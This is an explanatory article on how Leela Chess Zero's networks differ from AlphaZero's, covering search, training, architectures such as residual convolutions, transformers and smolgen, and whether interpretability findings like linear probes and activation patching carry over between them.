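# Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero: How the Networks Differ and Whether Interpretability Findings Carry Over

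## The two chess systems and what it means to study them from inside

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in December 2017, is a program that learns chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is a free chess engine that volunteers started a month later to reproduce AlphaZero's success with public code. Both systems combine a neural network that scores positions with a search that explores what could follow from them. DeepMind has never released AlphaZero's chess network, so outside researchers who want to know how a strong chess network chooses its moves study the internals of Lc0's networks instead. How far their findings apply to AlphaZero depends on which parts of the design the two systems share.

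### How both systems learn and play

Older engines such as Stockfish scored positions with formulas that experts wrote and tuned by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced the formula with a neural network that starts from random weights, and gave the system no chess knowledge beyond the rules. The network maps a position s to two outputs:

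(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy p gives a probability for each move. The value v is a single number that estimates the game's result, from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). The layers that produce p and v are called the policy head and the value head. Lc0's newer networks replace v with separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

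In a real game the network does not pick the move alone. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does, and it runs the network over and over. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* breaks the search into a loop. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves down a tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated. The network supplies a policy and a value for that position. The search then carries the value back up the path, and updates the visit count N and the average value Q of every position on the way. At each fork it follows the move with the highest sum Q + U, where

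U = c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits the move has had, N_total is the number of visits to the position before the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. A favoured move with P = 0.6, Q = 0.10 and 80 visits scores 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17. A neglected move with P = 0.1, Q = 0.05 and 4 visits scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the search tries the neglected move next. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits. AlphaZero examines about 80 thousand positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so its play depends heavily on the quality of the network's two outputs.

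The same search produces the training data. The system plays both sides of a game, and training then pushes v toward the final result z, and p toward π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Silver and colleagues minimise the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the result, and the second penalises a policy that disagrees with the search. The last term keeps the weights small (its c is a different constant from the one in the search). The updated network guides the next games, and the cycle repeats.

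The policy term pushes the network to match in one pass the visit shares π, which come from a search that looked ahead through hundreds of simulations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) note in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that this loss indirectly pushes the policy to anticipate the consequences of its moves. Lc0's policy trains on the same kind of target, so some look-ahead inside the network would be unsurprising in either system, whatever kind of layers it uses.

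Lc0 keeps the overall scheme, but volunteers' computers play the games and a central server trains networks on them. Its search also differs from AlphaZero's in some details. For a move with no visits yet, AlphaZero sets Q to 0, the value of a draw, while Lc0 starts from the parent position's Q and subtracts an amount that grows as the search reaches less likely moves. Search changes like this one can affect the network only through the games and visit counts in its training data.

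### The raw network and the full engine

Nearly all the interpretability studies examine the network without the search. They give it one position, run it once, and examine what happens between input and output. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses "Leela" to mean the network, not the MCTS system. McGrath and colleagues also studied AlphaZero's network without the search, because they wanted to understand the "intuitive" side of its play, and left the calculation by search for others to study.

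The raw network plays strong chess without search, but its moves can differ from the full engine's. The Lc0 network that Jenner and colleagues studied reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess with one pass per position. McGrath and colleagues call AlphaZero superhuman when its network is combined with MCTS. Explaining the network therefore explains only part of superhuman chess. The engine may play a sacrifice that the raw network misses, because the search can find that the resulting positions have high values. Any lookahead in the raw network happens inside a single pass, separately from the tree that MCTS builds.

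Two studies include the search, to different degrees. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) makes its main claims about the policy network and uses search only to examine the network's training target and the policy's effect on the engine. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) goes further by comparing the network's activations along better and worse lines of play from the search.

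### Why outsiders study Lc0, and which Lc0 they study

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) point out in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* that because AlphaZero's weights are closed, nobody outside DeepMind can repeat the AlphaZero experiments on the original network or try a new method on it. They add that training a similar network from scratch takes substantial computing power. McGrath and colleagues put some of their analyses online, including data on opening moves, but outsiders can't use these to examine how the network processes a new position.

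An outsider can do that with Lc0. The project publishes its finished networks and also checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Researchers need checkpoints to find out when in training a concept first appears. The legal position is also mostly clear. Jenner and colleagues report an open licence for the code and another for the training data, although they knew of none for the weights.

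Papers tend to present Lc0 as an open version of AlphaZero. Poupart calls it "the open-source version of Alpha Zero", and Hammersborg and Strümke write of "stand-in alternatives" and an "open-source AlphaZero". This is a fair description of the training method but a misleading one for some of the networks, because Lc0 has produced many over the years and they do not share one design. Hammersborg and Strümke deliberately chose T30, a family of networks with AlphaZero's convolutional architecture, in which each layer combines a square with its immediate neighbours. Recent studies use transformers, in which attention layers can combine information from any two squares. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reuses a transformer that Jenner and colleagues had adapted, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin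 and colleagues, 2026) studies a different one, BT4.

| Study | Network | Type | Use of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero's chess network | Convolutional | None |
| Hammersborg and Strümke | Lc0's T30 | Convolutional, almost identical to AlphaZero's | None |
| Poupart | An Lc0 network with extra output heads | Convolutional, with added units that reweight its channels | Compares lines of play from the search |
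| Jenner and colleagues | Lc0's T82, adapted to take only the current position | Transformer | None |
| *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* | The same adapted T82 | Transformer | None |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Lc0's T82 | Transformer | Side analyses only |
| Lin and colleagues | Lc0's BT4 | Transformer | None |

### How researchers look inside

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers, called its activations. Some methods only read the activations, while others change them and check how this affects the chosen move. Only methods that change the activations can show that they influence the network's choice.

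A linear probe reads information from a network's activations. The researcher picks a concept that a simple program can label, such as whether the side to move has the bishop pair (both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop), then records one layer's activations z for tens of thousands of positions and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b predicts the label. If the probe also predicts well on new positions, the layer holds the information in a form that is easy to read out.

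Probing needs controls because some concepts, such as the bishop pair, are already visible in the input. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw input and to random labels to tell what the network's layers had added. They acknowledge that even a perfect probe establishes only a correlation. The network might contain the information without using it to choose a move, or the probe might be detecting something else that tends to accompany the concept.

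Activation patching tests whether particular activations causally affect a network's output. Jenner and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook delivers mate on h4. They run the network on the original position and on a corrupted copy with a small change on h6. Then they run it on the original again, but in one layer they replace the activations of a single square, such as h4, with those from the corrupted run. If the probability of the knight sacrifice collapses, the activations on h4 held information that the network was using, even though no piece lands there until the third move.

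They measure the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is now the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1.5 lowers that probability from 50% to about 18%. They choose the corrupted copy carefully, because a drastic change to the board would disturb nearly every activation and reveal nothing specific about look-ahead. They keep only changes that sway the strong network but hardly affect a weaker one.

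Ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting it to zero. A transformer's attention layer contains several heads, and each head assigns every pair of squares a weight that sets how much information passes from one square to the other. In the knight puzzle, a researcher can zero the single weight that controls what passes from h4 to g6, which blocks that route and leaves the other weights unchanged. Lin and colleagues do something similar with "features", directions in the activations that often stand for a recognisable chess idea, such as the squares a bishop can reach. They subtract one feature's contribution at one layer, run the remaining layers as usual, and record how the move probabilities change.

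Patching and ablation provide causal evidence, but that evidence can be disputed. McGrath and colleagues warn that an edit may push the network into a state that no real position would produce, and the later layers may then compute nonsense. Editing the position instead of the activations is also difficult, because chess concepts are entangled. For example, a queen pinned to its king can't move out of danger without exposing the king to check. A large drop in probability is therefore stronger evidence when the same edit on other squares has little effect, and Jenner and colleagues include that comparison.

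The logit lens reads a network's activations without changing them. Sandmann and colleagues pass the activations of an intermediate layer directly through the policy head, as though the layers in between added nothing. This gives a full set of move probabilities at every depth of the network. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the preferred move is a queen move at the input, a capture in the early layers, a check by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The correct move, a knight sacrifice on g3, becomes the preferred one only in the final output. The lens shows which move can be read out at each depth, but an intervention is needed to show that later layers use that intermediate preference.

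### Three levels at which a finding can carry over

Whether a finding about Lc0 also applies to AlphaZero depends on how specific the finding is. The least specific claim is that the activations contain a given piece of information somewhere in the network. A more specific claim also gives the layer and square where the information is found. The most specific claim identifies the component that computes the information or moves it from one place to another.

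Jenner and colleagues make claims about T82 at all three levels. In the knight puzzle, their claim about presence is that the activations contain the rook's future move to h4. Their claim about location is that important information about this move is stored on the h4 square in the middle to late layers. At the level of components, they identify one attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, that often moves such information from the square of the future move to the square of the immediate one.

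AlphaZero's network could well represent the future rook move too, in which case the finding that this information is present would carry over. Its location is harder to carry over because the layers of the two networks do not line up one to one, so "layer 12" has no exact equivalent in AlphaZero. The square might still carry over, since AlphaZero's layers also keep separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The claim about the attention head cannot carry over as it stands, because AlphaZero has no attention heads. Some series of convolutions might do the same job, but a researcher would have to discover that separately.

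The head's number should matter little in a comparison. Even if the Lc0 project retrained T82 from different random weights, there would be no reason to expect the twelfth head to do the same job again. A sensible way to compare networks is to check whether the same kind of component does the same job in each.

The evidence is uneven across the levels. McGrath and colleagues plotted how well probes detected each concept at every layer and at many points in training, which supports claims about presence and about layers in AlphaZero. Outsiders can patch and ablate Lc0's networks but not AlphaZero's, so they have to infer any claim about a component of AlphaZero from the design of the two networks.

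## How the two networks are built

DeepMind published the design of AlphaZero's network, so it can be compared with Lc0's networks. In all of these networks, a long stack of layers called the body processes an input describing the position, and the policy and value heads use the output of the body's last layer. Lc0's inputs have stayed close to AlphaZero's, but its bodies have changed almost completely. Researchers place nearly all their probes and patches in the body, so most of the doubt about whether findings carry over concerns that part of the network.

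### AlphaZero's network from input to last layer

AlphaZero's input is a stack of 8×8 grids, called planes, each of which records one kind of fact about every square. McGrath and colleagues give the number of planes as 14h + 7, where h is the number of positions in the input. Of the 14 planes for each position, 12 show where each side's pieces are, with one plane per piece type, and 2 record repetitions. The other 7 planes hold the side to move, the four castling rights, the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the length of the game so far. AlphaZero normally uses h = 8, which covers the current position and the seven before it and gives 119 planes. The planes always show the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the network does not have to learn the game separately for White and Black.

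The body consists of convolutions. A convolution computes a square's new values from the 3×3 patch of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Each of AlphaZero's convolutions has 256 filters, and each filter produces one number per square, so every layer outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues' probes take these activations as input.

From the second layer on, each layer is a residual block:

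z_l = ReLU(z_{l−1} + g(z_{l−1}))

Here z_l stands for the activations after layer l. The function g consists of two more convolutions, with a normalisation step that keeps their outputs in a steady range. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If an activation is 4 and g contributes −1.5, the next layer holds 2.5, but if g contributes −6, the next layer holds 0. AlphaZero also caps every activation at 15. Because each block starts from a copy of the previous layer, a given activation tends to respond to similar patterns in neighbouring layers, as McGrath and colleagues confirmed.

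Accounts of AlphaZero differ on whether the body has 19 or 20 residual blocks. McGrath and colleagues' wording allows both counts, but it most naturally describes one input convolution followed by 19 residual blocks. They describe 20 layers and say that every block forms a layer, which suggests 20 blocks, but they give the residual formula only for layers 2 to 20. Layer 1 has to turn 119 planes into 256 channels (a channel is the 8×8 grid of numbers that one filter produces), so it can't just add its input to its output. Lc0's documentation counts the input convolution separately, so on that reading an Lc0 network with "20 blocks" has one more residual block than AlphaZero.

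Whether the network has 19 or 20 blocks makes little difference to its size. A 3×3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels has 9 × 256² = 589,824 weights, and each block has two of these convolutions, or about 1.18 million weights. Nineteen blocks therefore have 22.4 million weights and twenty have 23.6 million. The input convolution adds 0.3 million.

### Lc0's convolutional networks

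Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* lists 112 input planes, seven fewer than AlphaZero's 119. Lc0 uses one repetition plane per position where AlphaZero uses two, which removes eight planes. It also omits the plane for the length of the game and adds one plane of zeros and one of ones (119 − 8 − 1 + 2 = 112). The two constant planes are left over from earlier designs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Lc0's transformer design, explains that developers added them to help convolutional networks detect the edge of the board. None of these differences changes the information about the pieces, so they give little reason to expect different mechanisms in the two networks.

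T30, the family closest to AlphaZero's design, dates from early in the project, since a network from the later T40 family had already won a major engine tournament in May 2019, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. Even then, the design did not fully match AlphaZero's. After DeepMind published a fuller paper in December 2018, Leela's developers compared it with their own system. The differences they listed in Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* include some in the network architecture.

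Later convolutional networks added a more important change, the squeeze-and-excitation unit. The unit sits at the end of a residual block, after the two convolutions and before the addition. It works in four steps:

1. It averages each channel over all 64 squares, which leaves one number per channel (256 numbers in a network with 256 filters).
2. A small layer compresses these averages to about 32 numbers, and a second layer expands them to two numbers per channel, W and B.
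3. A sigmoid function squeezes W into a factor Z between 0 and 1.
4. The unit multiplies the whole channel by Z and adds B, on every square alike.

If Z is 0.1 for some channel, the block's contribution to that channel shrinks to a tenth of its size on every square. With 256 filters, the unit adds only about 25,000 weights to a block that already has 1.18 million.

AlphaZero's body has no squeeze-and-excitation units, so information reaches a distant square only by passing from neighbour to neighbour. A squeeze-and-excitation unit lets the state of the whole board affect every square within a single block. Because it uses an average for each channel, it records how strongly the channel responds but not where. That average could plausibly convey that few pieces remain, but hardly that the rook will land on h4. The network that Poupart studied has these units, so it is a less exact stand-in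 for AlphaZero than T30 is, especially for findings about board-wide concepts.

The convolutional networks also grew. Leela Chess Zero lists T40 at 20 blocks of 256 filters, and T60 at first 24 blocks of 320 filters and later 30 blocks of 384. The formula used above for AlphaZero, blocks × 2 × 9 × filters², gives about 24 million weights for T40, and 44 million and 80 million for the two T60 sizes. A network trained on T60's games won another major tournament in April 2020. A month later, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for a third output head, which predicts how many moves remain in the game.

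The line ended with T78. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* dates it to December 2021 and lists it at 194.5 million parameters. Monroe and colleagues describe a convolutional network called Leela-CNN, with squeeze-and-excitation, 512 filters and a depth of 40. It matches T78 in parameters and computation per position, so it is very probably the same network. The formula gives 189 million weights for it, within 3% of the published figure, which suggests the estimate for AlphaZero is sound too.

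### T82, the transformer in the look-ahead studies

Lc0's first transformer, BT1, followed in August 2022. The network that matters most for interpretability is T82, whose full name, T82-768x15x24h, gives its dimensions: a width of 768, 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. T82 was most likely released in 2023. It contains smolgen, a component that arrived with BT2 in March 2023 according to the project's timeline, and Jenner and colleagues call BT3, from October 2023, newer than T82.

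T82 takes in the same 112 planes but turns each square into a token with 112 numbers, one from each plane. The network then appends 64 more numbers to each token to describe how pieces can move between squares. According to Sandmann and colleagues, entry j for square i is 1 if some piece could move from i to j in one move on an empty board, 0 if none could, and −1 if i and j are the same square. A learned layer turns the resulting 176 numbers into 768. T82's input therefore includes a map of how pieces move, which AlphaZero had to learn from its training games. This makes it less surprising to find that T82 represents lines of movement between squares than it would be to find the same in AlphaZero.

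Each of the 15 layers has an attention part, where 24 heads move information between squares, followed by a small network called an MLP, which processes each square separately. The MLP expands each square's 768 numbers to 1,024 and then reduces them to 768. Language transformers usually expand to four times their width, so an unusually large share of T82's weights is in attention. Each layer outputs 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations across the board, three times as many as in AlphaZero.

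The two parts add their output to the running activations h as follows:

h′ = LayerNorm(α · h + attention(h))

h_next = LayerNorm(α · h′ + MLP(h′))

The constant α is about 2.34 and gives the existing activations more weight than the new contribution. LayerNorm shifts and rescales the 768 numbers on a square to a standard mean and spread. T82 normalises the running sum itself, as the original transformer of 2017 did, whereas most modern transformers normalise only the copy that enters each part.

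AlphaZero also transforms its running sum, since the ReLU in its formula comes after the addition. But a ReLU acts on each number separately, while LayerNorm rescales all the numbers on a square together. If a researcher removes a strong feature from one square in T82, the next LayerNorm changes everything else on that square. The same edit in AlphaZero would leave the other numbers there unchanged until the next convolution. This difference affects interpretability tools more than how the networks play, and Jenner and colleagues report that it was no obstacle in their experiments. Nobody can test LayerNorm's influence within Lc0 because every Lc0 transformer normalises this way, as Sandmann and colleagues note.

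### Smolgen: attention scores from the whole board

Smolgen is the part of T82 that departs furthest from a standard transformer. In ordinary attention, each square i produces a query q_i and each square j a key k_j, and the score for i reading from j depends on how well the two match. Smolgen adds a second term:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √32 + S(i, j)

The 32 is the length of the queries and keys. The network computes S from all 64 squares at once, separately for each head and layer. *Transformer Progress* describes the steps with typical sizes. A linear layer reduces each square to 32 numbers, for a total of 2,048 across the board. Another layer compresses these to 256 numbers that summarise the position. Each head gets its own list of 256 numbers from this summary, and a final matrix of 256 × 4,096 weights, shared by all the layers, turns each list into 64 × 64 scores.

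The developers first tried a fixed table of scores for each head, which let a head prefer, for example, pairs of squares a knight's move apart. They then reasoned that the right preferences depend on the position. In a position with locked pawns, distant squares should influence each other less than in an open one.

Monroe and colleagues measured how the two terms divide the work. They call smolgen's method Geometric Attention Bias, and they ran the test on Maia-3, a network of the same design that predicts human moves. Across 30,000 positions, they compared the scores with which squares read from the rest of the board:

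| Comparison (average correlation) | Smolgen-type term | Query–key term |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The smolgen-type term mostly encodes geometry. It changes completely from one square to another but stays fairly stable from position to position. The query–key term changes more with the position, and tends to direct all the squares in a position toward the same important places. The geometry still adapts somewhat to the position. In Leela-CF, a chess-playing transformer from the same paper, one head's bias covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in the game. The figures in the table come from a network trained on human games, so T82's could differ.

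Because of smolgen, an attention pattern in T82 has two sources: the query–key term and the term smolgen adds. Jenner and colleagues found heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, but they worked with the combined pattern without separating the two terms. They did check the head that links the future move's square to the immediate move's square, and found that the query–key term alone was enough to read off the future move's target. That link therefore seems to depend on what the two squares contain rather than on a general map of piece movement.

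AlphaZero has no counterpart to smolgen. Its filters apply the same weights in every position. Among Lc0's convolutional designs, squeeze-and-excitation comes closest because it also adjusts a layer according to the whole board, but it can only scale channels up or down, while smolgen changes which squares exchange information. If a study finds that a component of T82 does one job in the opening and another in the endgame, AlphaZero has no similarly direct way to switch between them.

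### BT4 and the designs after it

Lin and colleagues traced features in BT4, a network from February 2024. It keeps T82's 15 layers but widens them to 1,024 numbers per square, with 32 heads per layer and 1,536 units in each MLP. Its input also differs from T82's. The developers had noticed that the first attention layer in earlier transformers did very little, so from BT3 on, the network computes extra numbers for each square from the piece placement of the entire board and attaches them before the first layer.

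In T82, squares exchange no information before the first attention layer. When Jenner and colleagues alter a piece on h6, only the h6 token changes at the input, so they can use patching to follow the change as it spreads. In BT4, the same alteration can change all 64 tokens before the first layer. AlphaZero is closer to T82, since its first convolution spreads a change only to adjacent squares. Claims about where information first appears are therefore harder to apply to AlphaZero when they come from BT4 than when they come from T82, even though both Lc0 networks are transformers.

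Newer designs include Monroe and colleagues' Leela-CF, which has 191 million parameters and matches BT4 in layers, width, MLP size and computation, though their paper never calls it BT4. Other designs replace smolgen's approach with relative positions, so that the attention between two squares depends on how many ranks and files separate them. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) compared three ways of representing position and chose a scheme of this type. A network called BT5 appears to use one too, judging by the "rpe" (relative position encoding) in its file name. Posters in a 2025 TalkChess thread, *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz*, disagree about its strength. One calls a late version almost certainly stronger than BT4 in very slow games, while another replies that its training never finished and that only its policy is better. In December 2025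 the project's own list still named a version of BT4 as its network for engine competitions.

*LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0* makes it easier for Lc0's networks to depart further from AlphaZero's design. It introduces an interface between search and network that does not assume any particular architecture, and it supports a more flexible input format. Lc0 may therefore not keep the 112 input planes, the feature that has tied it most closely to AlphaZero.

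| Network | Year | Body | Size | Input | Policy head | Value head | Interpretability studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Input convolution and 19 residual blocks, 256 filters | About 23 million weights in the body | 119 planes, 8 positions | 73 move types per square | Single number | McGrath and colleagues |
| T30 | By 2019 | Residual convolutions, almost identical to AlphaZero's | Close to AlphaZero's | 112 planes, 8 positions | Scores for 1,858 moves | Single number | Hammersborg and Strümke |
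| T78 | 2021 | Residual convolutions with squeeze-and-excitation, 40 blocks, 512 filters | 194.5 million | 112 planes, 8 positions | Scores for 1,858 moves | Win, draw, loss | – |
| T82 | Probably 2023 | Transformer, 15 layers, width 768, 24 heads per layer | 109 million as usually cited | 112 planes and a map of piece moves; 8 positions, or 1 after fine-tuning | Start square × target square | Win, draw, loss | Jenner and colleagues; *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*; Sandmann and colleagues |
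| BT4 | 2024 | Transformer, 15 layers, width 1,024, 32 heads per layer | 191.3 million | 8 positions and a whole-board summary for each square | Start square × target square | Win, draw, loss | Lin and colleagues |

### How much larger the newer networks are

T82 has 109 million parameters according to Jenner and colleagues, nearly five times as many as AlphaZero's body. Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for the same network, which would make the ratio smaller.

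Smolgen's shared matrix probably explains the gap. All 15 layers use this matrix, which has 256 × 4,096 weights, or about 1.05 million, if T82 uses the typical sizes from *Transformer Progress*. Software that stores a separate copy for each layer would count 14 extra copies, adding 14.7 million weights. File sizes also support this explanation. BT3 has 105.5 million parameters and a 190 MB file, while T82's file is only 160–170 MB. So T82 most likely has about 95 million distinct weights.

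Many of those weights belong to smolgen. The attention and MLP weights come to 4 × 768² + 2 × 768 × 1,024, or 3.9 million per layer, and 59 million over 15 layers. That is about 2.6 times AlphaZero's 22.4 million. The project puts BT3, which has the same layers, width, heads and MLPs as T82, at 4.2 billion operations per position. AlphaZero needs about 1.5 billion, because a convolutional network uses each weight once on each of the 64 squares. T82 therefore does roughly three times as much computation per position. This difference in capacity is smaller than the parameter counts suggest, but T82 could still contain mechanisms that AlphaZero had no room to learn.

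Some newer Lc0 networks are smaller than older ones. BT1 had 92 million parameters, less than half of T78's 194.5 million, and BT2 had 82 million. BT3 grew to 105.5 million, and BT4 nearly doubled that to 191.3 million, slightly below T78. BT4 also needs about 39% less computation per position than T78, partly because smolgen uses many of its weights once per position, where a convolution would use them 64 times. Because BT4 and T78 are nearly equal in size, comparing them isolates the effect of architecture better than comparing BT4 with AlphaZero, which differs from it in both size and architecture.

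### The history that researchers removed

Some published findings concern a version of T82 that the Lc0 project never released. Like AlphaZero, the original T82 takes the current position and the seven before it as input. Jenner and colleagues needed altered copies of puzzles for activation patching, but these copies had no history. Inventing a plausible sequence of seven earlier positions for each copy would have been much harder than moving one piece.

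They first tried filling in the missing earlier positions with zeros, repeats of the current position, or an artificial but legal history. In most cases the choice hardly affected the network's output, but in some it changed the output a great deal, for reasons they could not identify. They therefore fine-tuned T82, training the finished network a little further until it behaved the same with or without the earlier positions, and ran all their experiments on this version.

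The fine-tuned network matched the original on puzzles and in games between the two, so they are equally strong, but they could still work differently. Jenner and colleagues offer only an informal observation about the mechanisms, which is that some heads they had interpreted before the fine-tuning still seemed to do the same job afterwards.

Sandmann and colleagues provide better evidence. They used the original T82 and downloaded the game each puzzle came from to recover its real history. They repeated the look-ahead tests on puzzles that the network ultimately gets wrong and found patterns similar to those in the fine-tuned version. Removing the history is therefore unlikely to have created the look-ahead results.

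AlphaZero does not seem to depend much on history either. McGrath and colleagues report only a marginal gain in performance from including earlier positions. History may matter more for predicting the moves of a particular kind of player. In Monroe and colleagues' networks for predicting human moves, adding seven earlier positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and the gain was largest for weak players.

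## The same concept probes run on both systems

Linear probes come closest to a direct comparison of AlphaZero and Lc0. McGrath and colleagues ran them on AlphaZero, and Hammersborg and Strümke later ran similar probes on Lc0's T30. The comparison tests whether a separate project, with its own code and self-play games, produces a network that holds the same chess information in roughly the same layers. It can't reveal much about the effect of design differences, because T30 has nearly the same architecture as AlphaZero.

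### What the probes found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues needed concepts that a program could label. They took 93 from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, including mobility, king safety and the total score of a position. They chose this old version because a book on AlphaZero's games had already compared the two engines in detail. They programmed another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a side has a pinned knight, has doubled pawns or can capture the enemy queen. Probing for all 209 concepts at each of 20 layers takes 4,180 probes per checkpoint.

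The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. The researchers trained most probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. For yes/no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left at least 50,363 training positions even for rare concepts. Because every checkpoint processed the same positions, any change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

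Each probe minimises its squared error plus a penalty, λ‖w‖₁, on the size of its weights. The penalty pushes most of the 16,384 weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the layer's activations. For numerical concepts the score is

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that has learned nothing scores 0. For yes/no concepts the score is 2 × accuracy − 1, so 50% accuracy gives 0 and 90% gives 0.8.

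| Concept | Probe results in AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from training step 64,000 on; very low early in training |
| Being in check; being able to capture the queen | Score rises over the first layers |
| Mate threat (the opponent could mate in one if it were their turn) | Score rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish 8's threats score | Fairly low; peaks in an early layer, then drops sharply |
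| Stockfish 8's imbalance score (which piece types each side has) | Readable from early layers but not from the last |
| Number of own pawns on the colour of one's only bishop | Low even at its peak |
| Piece count of one side | High everywhere, including the raw input |
| Random labels | Zero everywhere |

For many concepts, scores stay low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then climb quickly. In the trained network, these scores rise from layer to layer and level off at around layer 10. In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select a move or compute things that their list of concepts doesn't cover. Some concepts peak later. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, a 2026 paper on a different network, the AlphaZero plot shows the bishop pair most clearly very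 late in training, in the middle to late layers.

McGrath and colleagues take the mate-threat result as evidence that AlphaZero's raw network looks at least one move ahead, so the search does not do all of the calculation. To detect that the opponent threatens mate, the network has to represent a move the opponent could play and its result.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They attribute this to Stockfish searching deeper during exchanges, which means its evaluation function is rarely applied to a position halfway through one. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. Lc0 uses the same kind of search, so its networks should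 have to do the same.

The threats and imbalance scores drop in later layers, possibly because the network uses the information and then discards it, or because it re-encodes the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. There is some evidence that the final output doesn't depend on imbalance. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from six Stockfish concepts, imbalance had a weight of almost zero. Probing only the last layer would have missed this concept.

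### How high a score has to be

McGrath and colleagues probed an untrained network in addition to running controls on the raw input and on random labels. Their results show a weakness in the raw-input control. The difference in material between the two sides is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, so a linear probe could in principle compute it exactly from the input. But the raw-input probe failed to do this, and only the layers of a trained network gave good scores.

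They attribute the failure to the penalty on weights. The sum needs about 640 weights, one for each of five piece types, on both sides, on every square, and the penalty discourages the probe from using that many. So when a concept's score rises between the input and a middle layer, the network may have computed something new or just gathered scattered information into fewer activations.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) demonstrates the problem on Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, placing a disc usually flips some of the opponent's. A simple predictor based only on where each player placed discs, ignoring every flip, correctly labels 76% of squares as black, white or empty. So a probe that scores 76% on the model's activations is not evidence that the model tracks flips.

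The equivalent baseline for Stockfish's total score would be how well a material count alone predicts it, which none of the three controls measures. An r² of 0.75 means that the total score is easy to read from AlphaZero's middle layers, but part of that figure probably reflects just material.

The penalty can also lower scores. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a channel that marks the enemy queen's square whenever the queen can be captured. A full readout would need a weight on all 64 squares, but a sparse probe may keep only the squares where queens are most often captured. The probe would then score below 1 even though the channel contains all the necessary information.

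### How much two AlphaZero runs differ

Two networks trained by the same code also differ, so a comparison between AlphaZero and Lc0 needs a baseline. McGrath and colleagues provide one by repeating the probes on a second AlphaZero training run with a different random seed. They report "remarkable consistency" in how the concepts develop.

Unfortunately, the paper compares the two AlphaZero runs only in two sets of plots, with no number for the agreement. A correlation between the two runs' scores across all concepts, layers and checkpoints would have given later researchers a figure to compare with Lc0. If an Lc0 network differed from AlphaZero no more than the two AlphaZero runs differ from each other, there would be little reason to worry about the change of system, at least for these concepts.

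The runs agree much less about which moves to play. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs on the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which White's third move puts a bishop on b5. Grandmasters consider two of Black's replies, knight to f6 and pawn to a6, about equally good. Two runs gave the knight move 92.8% and 88.9% of the probability. The other two gave it 5.5% and 7.7%, and gave the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%. McGrath and colleagues do not identify which of these runs they probed, so the two probed runs may or may not prefer the same move.

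These results suggest that if an Lc0 network and AlphaZero prefer different moves in one position, that isn't a sign of a deeper difference, because the two AlphaZero training runs differ from each other just as much. It would be much more surprising if a concept that was easy to read in both AlphaZero runs were missing from an Lc0 network.

### The probes on T30

Hammersborg and Strümke set out to replicate the AlphaZero probes using only public resources. They chose 12 checkpoints of T30, spaced closely at the start of training and further apart later, and probed every residual block for eight concepts and one set of random labels. The concepts are being in check, a mate threat, a material advantage, a threat to the queen (one concept for each side), doubled pawns (one for each side), and an open file that both sides contest.

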